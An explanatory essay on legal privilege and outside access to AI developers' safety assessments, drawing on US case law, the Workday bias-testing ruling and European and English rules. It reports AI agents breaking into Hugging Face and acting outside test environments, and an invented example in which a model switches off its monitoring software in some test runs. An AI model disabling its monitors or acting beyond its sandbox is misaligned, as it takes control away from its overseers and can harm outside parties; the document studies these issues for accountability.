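# When outsiders may inspect AI developers' confidential and privileged safety assessments

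## What is a privileged safety assessment, and what would it mean to verify one?

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them for dangers before and after release. They test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, whether it deceives its users, and whether its safeguards work. A safety assessment is the developer's own record of this work. It covers what a model can do, how it behaves, what could go wrong and whether the protections are adequate. Developers publish part of the record and keep the rest private. An auditor, a regulator or a person suing over harm who wants to check the published part will soon need to know what the developer may refuse to show.

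Confidential material is anything a company keeps from the public, though a court or regulator can often still demand it. Privileged material is protected by a legal rule that lets the holder withhold it even from a court. In the United States, the main such rule is attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to obtain or give legal advice. A weaker rule protects work product, meaning material prepared because of expected litigation. Probably few safety assessments are privileged in full. More often, a file contains a few privileged pages, such as a lawyer's memo, among many that are only confidential.

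### The documents

The best-known safety document is the system card, which a developer publishes with a new model to describe its abilities and how it was tested. A risk report is broader. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes one every three to six months under its voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whether or not it has released anything. The report covers all its public models and some that only its staff use. It must describe the ways Anthropic thinks its models could contribute to a catastrophe, the evidence on each, the safeguards in place, and whether the benefits justify the remaining risk.

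Some assessments take the form of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for frontier developers, lists the parts of a safety case: a specific claim (such as that a model cannot meaningfully help with biological weapons), the evidence for it, the underlying assumptions, and the conditions under which the claim holds.

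The raw test results behind these polished documents are bulky and include prompts, transcripts of what the model did, scores, and testers' notes. When something goes wrong, there is also an incident investigation, which reconstructs that one event. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, the company wrote its own report and also let in three outsiders. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days of work on OpenAI's premises with more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. Their narrow remit excluded OpenAI's own investigation process and its planned fixes.

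The last kind is a lawyer's memo, which might advise whether a statute requires the company to report a test result, or how the result would look in a lawsuit. The memo may quote the test data at length, which is one reason people confuse the two.

### Why developers hold material back

A developer may withhold a passage from the public because it is commercially valuable, dangerous to publish, or privileged. The first two reasons account for most of the redactions that outsiders have been able to examine. When the non-profit evaluator METR compared the full and public versions of an Anthropic report on whether its models might sabotage the company's work, it found that Anthropic had cut technical details about how it filters training data, how it trains models and how one generation of models differs from the next. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025)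 accepted the two grounds Anthropic gave for these cuts, misuse risk and commercial sensitivity, neither of which involves legal advice.

Anthropic's current policy also suggests that its safety reports are not privileged. Anthropic lists four grounds for redacting the public version: legal obligations such as export controls and contracts, intellectual property, public safety, and personal privacy. The list is open-ended, but it does not include privilege. The company also commits to sharing the final, unredacted report with at least 200 employees, which would be odd for a privileged document. In *Applying legal privilege protection for red teaming, assessing generative AI systems*, the lawyers Eichen, Leong and Chuks-Okeke warn that a company can lose privilege by sharing a communication with staff who don't need to know it, and they advise keeping the group as small as possible.

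The three reasons for withholding material call for different answers. A company can show a trade secret to an inspector who has signed a nondisclosure agreement. It can show instructions for defeating a safeguard to an inspector who stores them securely, since the danger comes from publication. Privilege doesn't depend on how valuable or dangerous the content is, so a harmless memo from a lawyer can be privileged while an alarming test result may not be. A company that withholds something because it is "sensitive" has therefore not yet claimed that a court couldn't obtain it.

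A hidden passage can be important even when there is a legitimate reason to keep it secret. In the 2025 review, METR thought it right for Anthropic to withhold its estimates of how much more computing had gone into Claude Opus 4 than into an earlier model, even though they mattered to METR's view of what the model could do. METR asked Anthropic to summarise the withheld information, and the final public version mentions that METR received an estimate.

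### What an outsider might see

Outsiders may see an assessment at any of several levels of detail. The least detailed is a public summary, such as a press statement, a letter or a few paragraphs in a system card. In August 2026 Anthropic answered questions from a congressman, Casar, about three incidents in which its models had acted outside their test environments. It assured him that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the behaviour. Casar (2026) replied that this was "an assertion no one outside Anthropic can evaluate" while the company withheld the logs he had asked for. His objection was reasonable, because the company had reviewed 141,006 test runs and he could not tell even which models or what period they covered.

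A redacted report can be long and frank and still leave readers unable to evaluate its claims. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator thezvi (2026) reviewed the public version of the company's August 2026 report, credited the company with disclosing a good deal that it didn't have to, and found many of the report's later claims about hidden misalignment hard to evaluate as an outsider. Sometimes readers cannot even tell what subject the missing material covers. The contents page of the first risk report that Anthropic published under its current policy, in February 2026, has an entry reading only "Appendix redacted".

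The unredacted report fills those gaps. Outside reviewers chosen under the policy are to receive it with only the redactions that the law requires or that Anthropic needs "to maintain our legal rights". Anthropic's example of the second kind is information that it would lose the right to treat as confidential if it shared it, and it expects such cases to be uncommon. The quoted wording is probably broad enough to cover privileged advice too.

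Even a complete report is the developer's account of its evidence. With the underlying data and logs, a reviewer can examine the evidence itself, and by interviewing staff, a reviewer can learn things that nobody wrote down. METR has used a mix of these sources. For the 2025 review, it received sample data from Anthropic's tests and a draft critique by an internal team, and it questioned staff in writing and on calls. In a later case, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the material included five passages missing from a public report and answers to more than two dozen questions.

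Legal advice is the innermost layer and the only one that is privileged by default. An outsider can inspect all the other layers without seeing it.

### Checking a statement and judging a risk

Verifying an assessment can mean either checking a developer's claims about safety and security or evaluating its systems and practices against relevant standards. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes both in its definition of an audit.

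The first task is easier. Suppose a developer reports that a model's hacking ability falls just short of a dangerous level. The Frontier Model Forum describes three ways to confirm such a statement. A reviewer can rerun the tests to see whether the results match. A reviewer can also examine the method to judge whether the hacking exercises measure real offensive ability or only skill at solving puzzles. Or the reviewer can check the reasoning from the results to the conclusion for weak steps. All three approaches stay within the developer's own framework. An assessor can also run its own tests outside that framework, which the Forum counts as a separate function.

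A conclusion can be right even when the evidence offered for it is too weak. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low. METR agreed with the claim, but would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's report. It was persuaded by other evidence, including its own tests of the model, Claude Opus 4.6, and the absence of public reports that the model was automating any important field.

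An assessment's conclusion can also be wrong when each statement in it is accurate, because of something nobody thought to include. Anthropic's February 2026 report left out the platforms through which outside contractors rate and test its models. The filters that block help with biological weapons had not run on that traffic for eleven months, or about 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic later raised its rating of the risk in February from very low to low. A reviewer who confirmed the report line by line would have missed the problem unless they were also free to ask what the report left out.

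Better access does not settle whether a risk is acceptable. Two reviewers may agree that a model adds a small chance of a very large disaster and still disagree about releasing it, because they weigh the benefits differently or because one thinks a rival would release something worse. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and a designated safety officer normally make that decision. An outside reviewer can disagree publicly but cannot veto the decision.

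### Who might inspect

| Inspector | Where its power comes from | What it can obtain | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private auditor | A contract with the developer | Whatever the contract provides | The developer chooses the auditor and usually pays |
| Non-profit evaluator | An agreement with the developer | Whatever the developer agrees to show | The developer can decline or withdraw |
| Regulator or attorney general | Statute | Documents and answers, under compulsion | The scope of the statute; privilege |
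| Court | Authority over the parties to a case | Relevant evidence; a judge may read disputed papers privately | Someone must first bring a case; privilege |
| Opposing litigant | The rules of pre-trial disclosure | Relevant documents and sworn testimony | The judge's limits; privilege |

The first two inspectors depend on goodwill. In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a joint study. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) discloses that each company could redact its own non-public information, and could withdraw without any announcement until it approved such information for publication. The companies had no right to approve the public report as a whole, which METR considered an improvement on earlier arrangements. But METR acknowledged that its need for good working relationships had affected some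 of its judgement calls.

A public investigator does not have to rely on a company's goodwill. According to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026), California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served OpenAI with a subpoena on September 29, 2026, as part of an investigation that began with the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI's spokesperson, quoted in CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*, said the company looked forward to providing information. OpenAI had less choice about doing so than Anthropic had with Casar, because a letter from a single member of Congress cannot compel a response. But a subpoena does not by itself override privilege, so a company that receives one can still withhold its lawyers' advice.

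### An invented example

Suppose a fictional developer called Larkfield is about to release a model. Its test team runs twelve series of trials. In eleven, the model behaves as intended. The twelfth checks whether the model interferes with the software that monitors it, and in 6 of 200 runs the model switches the monitor off. The head of testing puts the results in a spreadsheet and sends it to the head of safety, with a copy to the company's lawyer. The lawyer replies with a memo on whether a state reporting law applies and how a plaintiff might use the result. In the same memo, the lawyer suggests that the public summary should "focus on the main findings". A week later, Larkfield publishes a summary that omits the twelfth series and says testing "found no significant attempts to evade oversight".

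Much of this is fact: the model switched off the monitor six times, the logs record it, certain people received the spreadsheet on a certain day, and the summary omits the series. Sending a copy to a lawyer does not change those facts. Eichen and colleagues explain that courts do not let a company shield routine work merely by involving an attorney, and that employees can be questioned under oath about facts even if they learned them only from a privileged report. Their article advises companies on how to keep test results protected, so this concession carries some weight.

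The lawyer's reading of the reporting law and the estimate of what a plaintiff could do are both legal advice, so Larkfield could very likely refuse to hand over those paragraphs.

The suggestion about the summary is harder to classify. Larkfield would call it advice on legal exposure, and an opponent would call it public relations advice from a lawyer. The two sides might also disagree about the twelfth series. If the lawyer had commissioned it in order to advise on the reporting law, Larkfield would have a better claim to protect the written report on it, though no court had ruled directly on privilege for this kind of AI testing when Eichen and colleagues wrote. They might also dispute whether the summary is false. Larkfield's engineers may believe that a fault in the test software caused all six failures, or that 3 per cent is not "significant".

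An outside reviewer could verify much of this without reading the memo. Comparing the list of test series with the summary reveals the omission, and the logs, with a rerun if necessary, would show whether the failures were real. The memo might also show why the result was omitted and who knew about it. An auditor usually doesn't need that information, but a court deciding whether Larkfield deceived anyone may need it.

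## When does legal privilege cover a safety assessment?

Larkfield's legal advice and its test logs are easy to classify, but much of a real safety file falls between them. For example, lawyers may have helped design a test, or an engineer may have prepared a spreadsheet for counsel. No federal statute lists which of these documents are privileged. Congress left that question to the federal courts, and the litigation specialist Favro, in *AI Governance*, expects them to apply their traditional principles to AI records.

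### The elements of attorney-client privilege

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, set out an eight-part test in *United States v. Ruehle* (2009). A client must (1) seek legal advice (2) from a professional legal adviser acting in that role. The communication must (3) relate to that purpose, (4) be made in confidence and (5) come from the client. The client can then (6) insist on permanent protection (7) against disclosure by itself or its lawyer, (8) unless it has waived the privilege. The privilege also covers the lawyer's replies. Whoever claims the privilege must prove every part, and there are exceptions, such as when a client uses a lawyer's help to commit a fraud.

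Most problems with claiming privilege for safety assessments arise under parts 2 to 4. A company lawyer who edits a system card for tone is probably not acting as a legal adviser. A communication may also never have been confidential. William Ruehle, the finance chief of the chip maker Broadcom, told the company's lawyers about its stock-option practices. The Ninth Circuit held that he had not spoken in confidence, because he meant the information to be passed on to Broadcom's outside auditors. A developer that writes an assessment for an outside reviewer to read has the same problem.

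Under part 5, a court must decide who speaks for a company. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), a drug maker learned that a foreign subsidiary had paid officials to win government business. Its general counsel sent a confidential questionnaire to managers abroad, and he and outside lawyers interviewed those managers and about 33 other employees. The tax authorities demanded the answers and the interview notes. The appeals court had limited the privilege to the senior people who decide how a company acts on legal advice. The Supreme Court rejected that limit because junior employees often have the information a lawyer needs. It found the answers privileged because the employees had spoken to counsel on their superiors' orders, about their own duties, knowing that the company wanted legal advice. An engineer who answers a lawyer's questions about a failed safeguard is in much the same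 position.

The Court added that privilege covers communications but not the facts in them. A message to a lawyer stays private even if it contains only facts, as a federal court in Florida confirmed in April 2026, according to McGuireWoods' *Courts Deal With Corporate Employees' Purely Factual Communications*. So an opponent may ask Larkfield's head of testing how often the model switched off the monitor, but not what the head of testing wrote to a lawyer about it. Giving existing logs to a lawyer does not protect them, because the Supreme Court held in *Fisher v. United States* (1976) that if a client would have had to produce a document, the lawyer who now holds it must produce it too.

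This leaves the opponent with more work. The Court in *Upjohn* accepted that reading the questionnaires would have been more convenient for the government, but noted that the government could question the employees itself and had already interviewed about 25 of them. Questioning is a poorer substitute when the evidence is an AI test. A bribe takes place whether or not a lawyer asks about it, but Larkfield's 6 failures in 200 runs came to light only because somebody ran the test, and nobody remembers 200 transcripts. If a court treats the results themselves as part of the communication with counsel, an opponent without access to the model may have no other way to learn them.

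### Documents with more than one purpose

People at a developer rarely write about a safety problem for legal reasons alone. In one email, an employee might ask whether the law requires a report, whether to delay the release and how long a fix would take. *In re Grand Jury* (2021) concerned a law firm that gave a client legal advice on tax and also prepared the client's tax returns, which is not legal work. The Ninth Circuit held that judges must identify the primary purpose of each communication. If that purpose was business, the document is not privileged, even if the writer also wanted legal advice.

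The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, had applied the privilege more broadly in *In re Kellogg Brown & Root* (2014). A whistleblower alleged that a military contractor had inflated costs and accepted kickbacks in Iraq. The contractor's legal department had investigated under the company's code of conduct, and defence regulations required contractors to have such a compliance programme. The trial judge decided that the company would have investigated even if it had not wanted legal advice, and ordered it to hand over the reports. The appeals court overturned the order. It saw no point in searching for a single main purpose when motives overlap, and asked only whether legal advice was "one of the significant purposes" of the investigation.

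If a judge thinks a Larkfield memo was mostly about product planning but also, to a substantial degree, a request for legal advice, the memo would be privileged in Washington, D.C., but probably not in San Francisco. The Ninth Circuit, which covers San Francisco, saw merit in the Washington approach but left open whether to adopt it, and expected the difference to matter only in close cases. The Supreme Court heard argument on the question in January 2023, then dismissed the case without a ruling. In a civil suit based on state law, even a federal court uses the state's privilege rules. California's supreme court looks at the dominant purpose of the whole relationship between lawyer and client, which can suit a company better than a test applied to each document.

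### Work product

A developer that cannot show a legal purpose may still argue that it prepared the material because it expected litigation. In *Hickman v. Taylor* (1947), the lawyer for the owners of a sunken tugboat had interviewed the survivors, and the lawyer for a drowned crewman's family wanted their statements. The Supreme Court held that attorney-client privilege did not cover the statements, but it refused to let one side obtain material the other had prepared for litigation without showing a need for it.

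Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 26(b)(3) now protects documents that a party or its representative, such as a consultant, prepares in anticipation of litigation or for trial. An opponent can still obtain them by showing that it has a substantial need for them and could not get the equivalent elsewhere without undue hardship. Even then, the judge must protect the lawyers' mental impressions, conclusions, opinions and legal theories. An outsider seeking the logs of an AI test might well meet the standard for disclosure if the developer has since retrained or deleted the model, because nobody could repeat the runs and the logs would have no equivalent.

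Many federal courts protect a document only if the company made it because of the prospect of litigation, and deny protection if the company would have made much the same document anyway. A 1970 note by the rule's drafters also excludes material that a company assembles in the ordinary course of business or under public requirements unrelated to litigation. This makes a developer's ordinary pre-release tests harder to protect. The developer may reasonably expect that someone will sue over its models one day, but it would have to test them in any case.

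### Mobley v. Workday

The closest ruling so far on privilege for AI safety testing concerns hiring software. Derek Mobley says he applied unsuccessfully for more than a hundred jobs through the platform of Workday, a business-software company. He alleges that its screening tools discriminated against him based on race, age and disability. He and other applicants asked the court to order Workday to hand over its internal bias tests. In an order filed on May 29, 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler of the federal court in San Francisco refused, holding that the test data, the testing code and the results were privileged.

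Beeler applied the eight-part test to an account of the testing that came largely from Workday. In a written declaration, one of its in-house lawyers described tests of Candidate Skills Match, a feature that measures how well an applicant's skills fit a job. Workday said its lawyers had directed the work and curated the data, and that it wanted the results for legal advice, not business use. Only people who needed the material for that advice had access to it, and no regulator had received it. Houston Harbaugh's *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed*, a commentary by a firm that defends employers, stresses that Beeler required more than lawyers' direction; she relied on their part in choosing what to test.

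The plaintiffs' main objection was that data are facts. The two sides had been arguing about this for at least a year. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2025), an earlier order from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Judge Beeler recorded the plaintiff's view that any privilege covered only communications about the data. Workday had replied that even the underlying data were work product, because its lawyers had to curate them. She asked for fuller briefs, and in 2026 she decided the point under attorney-client privilege rather than the work-product doctrine.

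She accepted the rule in *Upjohn* but found that the case was different because it concerned what employees told lawyers, not data that lawyers had selected. She considered *Suboh v. BellSouth* (2004) a better guide. In that case, a federal court in Georgia held that the raw data behind a statistical analysis are not privileged, but that a lawyer's choices about what to compile and how to organise and analyse it may be, because they can reveal the lawyer's thinking. According to Houston Harbaugh, Workday claimed privilege over the lawyers' selection of data, not over the raw applicant records.

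This reasoning suits the design of a test better than its result. A lawyer's decision to compare applicants over 50 with applicants under 30 reveals something about the lawyer's legal theory, but if the software then rates the older group lower, that is a fact about the software. Beeler protected the results along with the design, so the plaintiffs could not learn even the outcome from Workday's files. Under *Upjohn*, they could still try to question Workday's employees about it under oath, but how much they could learn that way is uncertain if only the lawyers and a few technical staff saw the figures.

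The plaintiffs also argued that Workday's lawyers had acted as business advisers and that data scientists had written the code. According to Favro, Beeler replied that the code's technical nature made no difference because the lawyers had closely guided the tests in order to give legal advice. Favro contrasts this with a 2025 ruling in the copyright litigation over OpenAI's models. A party in that case claimed privilege for a spreadsheet of prompts and the model's outputs, which is roughly what a log of safety tests contains. The court found that the spreadsheet was a business document despite lawyers' apparent involvement in it.

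Finally, the plaintiffs argued that Workday had waived the privilege by publishing an "AI Fact Sheet" saying that it tested for bias. Beeler held that merely mentioning the tests' existence outside the lawsuit was not enough, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*. The plaintiffs also pointed out that Workday had not kept its audit data from 2023 and 2024, and that an external auditor had seen the 2023 test data for Spotlight, a tool for reviewing candidates, but neither point persuaded her. Other companies should be cautious about relying on her view of the auditor's access, because the data concerned one product and dated from the year before Workday bought HiredScore, the company that developed it.

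Beeler found that the tests had some value as evidence, even if they were not the best evidence of discrimination, so privilege kept useful material from the plaintiffs. The plaintiffs did obtain the reports on its own workforce that Workday files with two federal agencies, one responsible for employment discrimination and the other for government contractors. Workday uses the same AI tools on its own applicants, and Beeler thought the reports could show what the company knew about differences between groups. She did not make Workday produce its customers' applicant records, because its contracts gave it no right to obtain them on demand.

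Lawyers' accounts of the order differ on whether it covered the historical data behind the tests. *Behind the Privilege Shield* (Silva Blanco, Medeiros and Ross, 2026) says that Workday had to produce the data. Maatman and colleagues mention only the workforce reports when describing what Beeler ordered Workday to hand over. Workday may have handed over the historical data without an order, since it did not claim that raw records were privileged.

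On June 24, 2026, District Judge Rita Lin let the ruling stand, calling it well reasoned. It is still one magistrate judge's decision in a dispute about evidence, and no other court has to follow it. The ruling also limits what Workday can argue. Beeler rejected the waiver argument partly because Workday had not claimed in the lawsuit that its tools were unbiased, and Houston Harbaugh warns that a defendant who cites favourable test results risks having to produce the data. Workday's recent defences do not depend on the bias tests. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that on November 10 the company asked Lin to stop applicants from suing as a group, arguing that its customers made the hiring decisions and that nothing showed its AI had scored the more than 15,000 people who had joined the age claim.

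### Reports the company would have commissioned anyway

Companies have had less success in protecting the reports that security firms write after a data breach. Capital One, an American bank, had used the security firm Mandiant since 2015. After a hacker obtained data on about 100 million people in 2019, the bank's outside lawyers signed a further agreement with Mandiant for the same services on the same terms, except that Mandiant would now work under the lawyers and report to them. Capital One claimed that the resulting report was work product, but in 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank to produce it. Although lawsuits were clearly coming, the court found that the bank had not shown that Mandiant would have written a different report without them. Capital One had classed Mandiant's retainer as a business expense, and about fifty employees, four regulators and an accounting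 firm had received the report.

The law firm Clark Hill made a more careful argument in 2021, after hackers published information about one of its clients, a Chinese dissident, and he sued. The firm said it had run two investigations, one by its usual security company for business reasons and one by the consultants Duff & Phelps for its lawyers. The judge did not believe there had been two separate investigations. He saw no sign that the usual company had produced any findings of its own, and Clark Hill had shared the Duff & Phelps report with its technical staff and the FBI. He rejected attorney-client privilege as well, because the firm had wanted the consultants' security expertise rather than legal advice. He ruled this way even though courts in Washington, where he sat, apply the more generous test for mixed purposes.

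In a third case, also from 2021, lawyers for the convenience store chain Rutter's had hired the security firm Kroll to find out whether anyone had broken into its payment systems. A federal court in Pennsylvania held that a company still trying to learn whether a breach has occurred is not yet preparing for a lawsuit about it. The court also found that Kroll's report contained facts and not legal advice.

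A company can keep a report for its lawyers private if it also runs a truly separate investigation for business purposes. After the data breach at the retailer Target, one team investigated for business purposes and another for outside counsel, and a court found the second team's work privileged. Eichen and colleagues recommend the same arrangement for adversarial testing of AI. They advise companies to use different people for each investigation and to have the lawyers hire an outside testing firm that did not carry out the business tests.

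The breach rulings do not directly contradict Beeler's. Capital One claimed only work product, which depends on expected litigation, while Beeler asked whether Workday wanted legal advice. But the judges in the breach cases closely examined what the company would have done without its lawyers, and Beeler largely accepted Workday's word that the tests had no business use. That is the weakest part of her decision, because a company that sells hiring software has strong commercial reasons to check it for bias, and Workday said publicly that it did. She might have ruled differently if she had seen evidence that engineers changed the product because of the results.

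### Three kinds of safety test

A test that a developer's own published safety policy requires will rarely be privileged, because the policy is evidence that the developer would have run the test without a lawyer's request. A developer could cite *Kellogg Brown & Root*, where an investigation under a company's code of conduct was privileged, but in that case lawyers were investigating suspected breaches of the law. A test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon answers a technical question that managers need answered before they can decide on a release. If Larkfield's policy had promised the test of interference with monitoring, its lawyer could hardly claim later to have commissioned that test for legal advice.

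Privilege is also unlikely to cover a test that a statute requires, at least where the developer must give the results to a regulator. In *United States v. Richey* (2011), the Ninth Circuit held that privilege did not cover a property appraisal that taxpayers had to attach to their tax return, because the appraisal's purpose was to support the return. It was not work product either, because the taxpayers would have needed it even without a dispute with the tax authorities. A mandatory safety report looks very similar. A lawyer's memo about whether the report satisfies the statute, however, would normally be privileged. *Kellogg Brown & Root* helps a developer here, because it establishes that a legal duty to investigate does not rule out a genuine wish for legal advice.

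Statutory testing therefore gives companies a reason to test twice. Houston Harbaugh recommends keeping the tests that inform legal advice separate from those that show compliance, and HR Law Watch's *AI in Workforce Decisions* (2026) urges employers to structure their AI assessments to make the most of privilege. An AI developer could follow this advice by running a standard set of tests for the regulator and a harsher set for its lawyers, but this would compromise safety. To keep the harsher results privileged, the developer would have to share them only with the people dealing with the legal risk, who might not include the engineers who could repair the model. If it used the results to repair the model, an opponent could argue that the tests had served a business purpose from the start.

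A developer's claim to privilege is strongest for an inquiry that its lawyers commission after something has gone wrong. Suppose that one of Larkfield's models breaks into another company's network. Larkfield could immediately expect a lawsuit, and under *Upjohn* its lawyers' interviews with engineers would be privileged, as would their analysis of whether Larkfield is liable. But Larkfield would also need to know how the model got out and how to stop it happening again, whether or not anyone sued. If it commissioned only one report and used it for the repairs, a court that followed the breach cases would probably order Larkfield to produce it. If it ran a separate engineering investigation, the lawyers' report would have a fair chance of staying private. In either case, the other side could still obtain the logs of what the model did.

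### Europe and England

The same file can have a different status abroad. In *Akzo Nobel* (2010), the EU's Court of Justice held that two emails between a manager and the company's in-house lawyer, which European Commission officials had copied during a competition investigation, were not privileged. In such Commission investigations, privilege covers only communications with an independent lawyer for the purposes of the client's defence. The court reasoned that an employed lawyer, even one who belongs to a national bar, depends too much on the employer to count as independent. Under a 1982 decision, the lawyer must also have the right to practise in a member state. A memo to a developer's managers from its in-house counsel in San Francisco would fail on both grounds. *Akzo Nobel* does not govern investigations by national authorities, which follow national law, and the court did not consider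 inquiries into AI safety.

English law protects advice from in-house lawyers but defines the client more narrowly than *Upjohn* does. Under a 2003 Court of Appeal decision, only employees whom the company has authorised to seek and receive legal advice count as the client, so legal advice privilege does not cover what other employees tell the lawyers. A company can still rely on litigation privilege if it reasonably expected adversarial proceedings and created the document mainly for use in them.

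The Court of Appeal applied that second rule in *SFO v. ENRC* (2018). Lawyers for ENRC, a mining company, had interviewed current and former employees about alleged bribery, and forensic accountants had reviewed its books. The Serious Fraud Office, which prosecutes major fraud and corruption, wanted the material. The trial judge ordered ENRC to hand over most of it, partly because she thought the company had not yet had good reason to expect a prosecution. The Court of Appeal disagreed, and added that work done to avoid a prosecution deserves the same protection as work done to fight one. The judges indicated that they would have departed from the narrow definition of the client if they could, but said only the Supreme Court could change it. For now, an engineer's interview with an AI developer's lawyers could be privileged in England if it followed an incident serious enough to make a prosecution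 or lawsuit likely, but probably not if it was part of a routine review before release.

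## When can a court or investigator break the privilege?

A subpoena orders its recipient to hand over documents or testify. Some agencies can issue a similar order, called a civil investigative demand, while they are still deciding whether to sue. Both orders cover confidential material, so a developer cannot refuse to produce a test result merely because it is a trade secret, although it can ask for limits on who sees it. The developer can normally withhold privileged material. Larkfield, the invented developer, would have to hand over its spreadsheet of results but could withhold its lawyer's interpretation of the reporting law.

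When a company resists an investigator's subpoena, the investigator usually has to ask a judge to enforce it. In *Meta Platforms v DC* (2023), the District of Columbia was investigating whether Meta had exaggerated how strictly it policed false claims about COVID-19 vaccines, and it subpoenaed documents on how Meta enforced its policies. A trial judge ordered Meta to comply. Meta lost its appeal, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Must Turn Over Info on Covid Misinformation Enforcement* (2023), because neither the First Amendment nor a federal law on stored communications barred the subpoena. An investigator of an AI developer would probably want to compare the company's public statements about safety with its internal records, as the District did with Meta.

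The subpoena that California's attorney general served on OpenAI in September 2026 covers more than the Hugging Face break-in. The California Department of Justice describes it as part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and risks involving the company's models. According to CBS News, OpenAI had disclosed the previous week that its agents had also interacted in unexpected ways with Securities and Exchange Commission and Census Bureau websites. Logs of such events are ordinary evidence and do not become privileged because OpenAI's lawyers hold copies.

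The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, confirmed in mid-October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. It sought documents on safety incidents and safeguards, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. An executive who testifies can expect to answer questions about what the models did and what the company knew, but can decline to repeat the lawyers' advice.

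### Privilege logs

The FTC's rules, like those of the federal courts, require a company that withholds documents as privileged to list them in a privilege log. The log gives each document's author, recipients, date and subject without revealing the privileged content, as Favro explains in *Lessons from the OpenAI Litigation on Safeguarding Privileged Information*. Larkfield's entry for its spreadsheet might read "head of testing to head of safety, copy to counsel, monitoring tests". Because the lawyer received only a copy, an opponent would argue that the sender wanted the head of safety to act on the results.

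The opponent can object that a log entry is too thin to assess or that the document isn't privileged. Some claims are absurd, and Favro mentions a litigant that tried to withhold a picture of a toilet. If the two sides can't agree, the company still has to prove its claim, and a judge can demand a better log or sworn explanations, or read the document privately.

In October 2025 a federal court in New York went through OpenAI's internal messages in this way in the copyright litigation over its models. OpenAI had blacked out parts of conversations on Slack, a workplace messaging service, including some about "model safety and training". In one exchange, employees considered not following legal advice but did not say what the advice was. The court ordered OpenAI to produce most of the withheld text because it neither contained legal advice nor asked for it. It let OpenAI withhold two passages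 that recorded what its lawyers had said. On its general counsel's instructions, OpenAI had also set up a Slack channel for legal questions, and the court judged the messages there one at a time.

That method works poorly when the log is very long. In 2020 the FTC sued Facebook, now Meta, accusing it of running an illegal monopoly. Law & Crime's *Judge Orders Meta to Review Privilege Claims After FTC Reported 'Shocking' Concession* (2022) reports that the agency told the judge two years later that more than half of a sample of the company's privilege claims had turned out to be unfounded. The judge ordered Meta to recheck 2,500 entries, less than one per cent of the total.

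A company can also correct its privilege log too late for the correction to be of much use. *Meta To Face Sanctions Bid Over Addiction MDL Privilege Log* (Atkins, 2026) reports that, in separate litigation over social media's effects on young people, Meta took 73,841 documents off its privilege logs and produced them months after the deadline for gathering evidence.

### Substantial need for work product

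An opponent who meets the test of substantial need and undue hardship can obtain work product without showing that the company did anything wrong. Judges are more likely to find the test met when a witness has died or forgotten the events, or when physical evidence no longer exists. Convenience is not enough, and the ordinary cost of questioning a few witnesses does not usually count as undue hardship, though an unusual expense may.

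Suppose Larkfield expects a lawsuit after an incident and its lawyers run 5,000 new trials of the model. If the plaintiff can repeat the trials on the same model, Larkfield has a good argument for withholding its results. That argument is much weaker if Larkfield has since deleted the model.

Larkfield could make disclosure harder by having its lawyers hire an outside testing firm that will not testify at trial. Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 26(b)(4)(D) protects what such a consultant knows or thinks unless "exceptional circumstances" make it impracticable to get the same facts or opinions another way. In *Delcastor v. Vail Associates* (1985), a federal court in Colorado found such circumstances because only one side's expert had examined the site of a mudslide before conditions changed. Retraining a model after an incident could create a somewhat similar problem if other experts can no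 longer test the earlier version.

A party's need for evidence does not overcome attorney-client privilege, so it mattered that Judge Beeler put Workday's bias tests under that privilege. If she had treated the results as work product, the job applicants could have argued for access on the ground that they had no other way to get them.

### The crime-fraud exception

A client who uses a lawyer's help to commit a crime or fraud loses attorney-client privilege for the communications involved, and courts apply a similar exception to work product. But the proof may be in the documents that the client refuses to show. The U.S. Supreme Court addressed this problem in *United States v. Zolin* (1989).

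While investigating the tax returns of L. Ron Hubbard, the founder of the Church of Scientology, the US Internal Revenue Service sought two tapes of conversations with lawyers. It already had partial transcripts. The Ninth Circuit had held that evidence of fraud must come from a source independent of the tapes, so a judge could not listen to them to decide the question. The Supreme Court rejected that rule. It held that a judge may review the material privately only if the party attacking the privilege offers enough evidence for a reasonable belief that the review may reveal proof that the exception applies. That party can use any relevant evidence that is not privileged and that it obtained lawfully. The judge may still decline to read the material, for instance because there is too much of it or it matters little to the case.

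Meeting this low threshold only allows the judge to review the documents. The opponent must show more before it can see them, and the Court in *Zolin* did not decide how much more. The District of Columbia's courts require probable cause, which means reasonable grounds to believe that the client misused the lawyer's help. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York and two neighbouring states, also requires probable cause to believe both that the particular communication furthered the crime and that the client intended it to facilitate or conceal the crime. In civil cases, the Ninth Circuit requires proof that the exception more likely than not applies.

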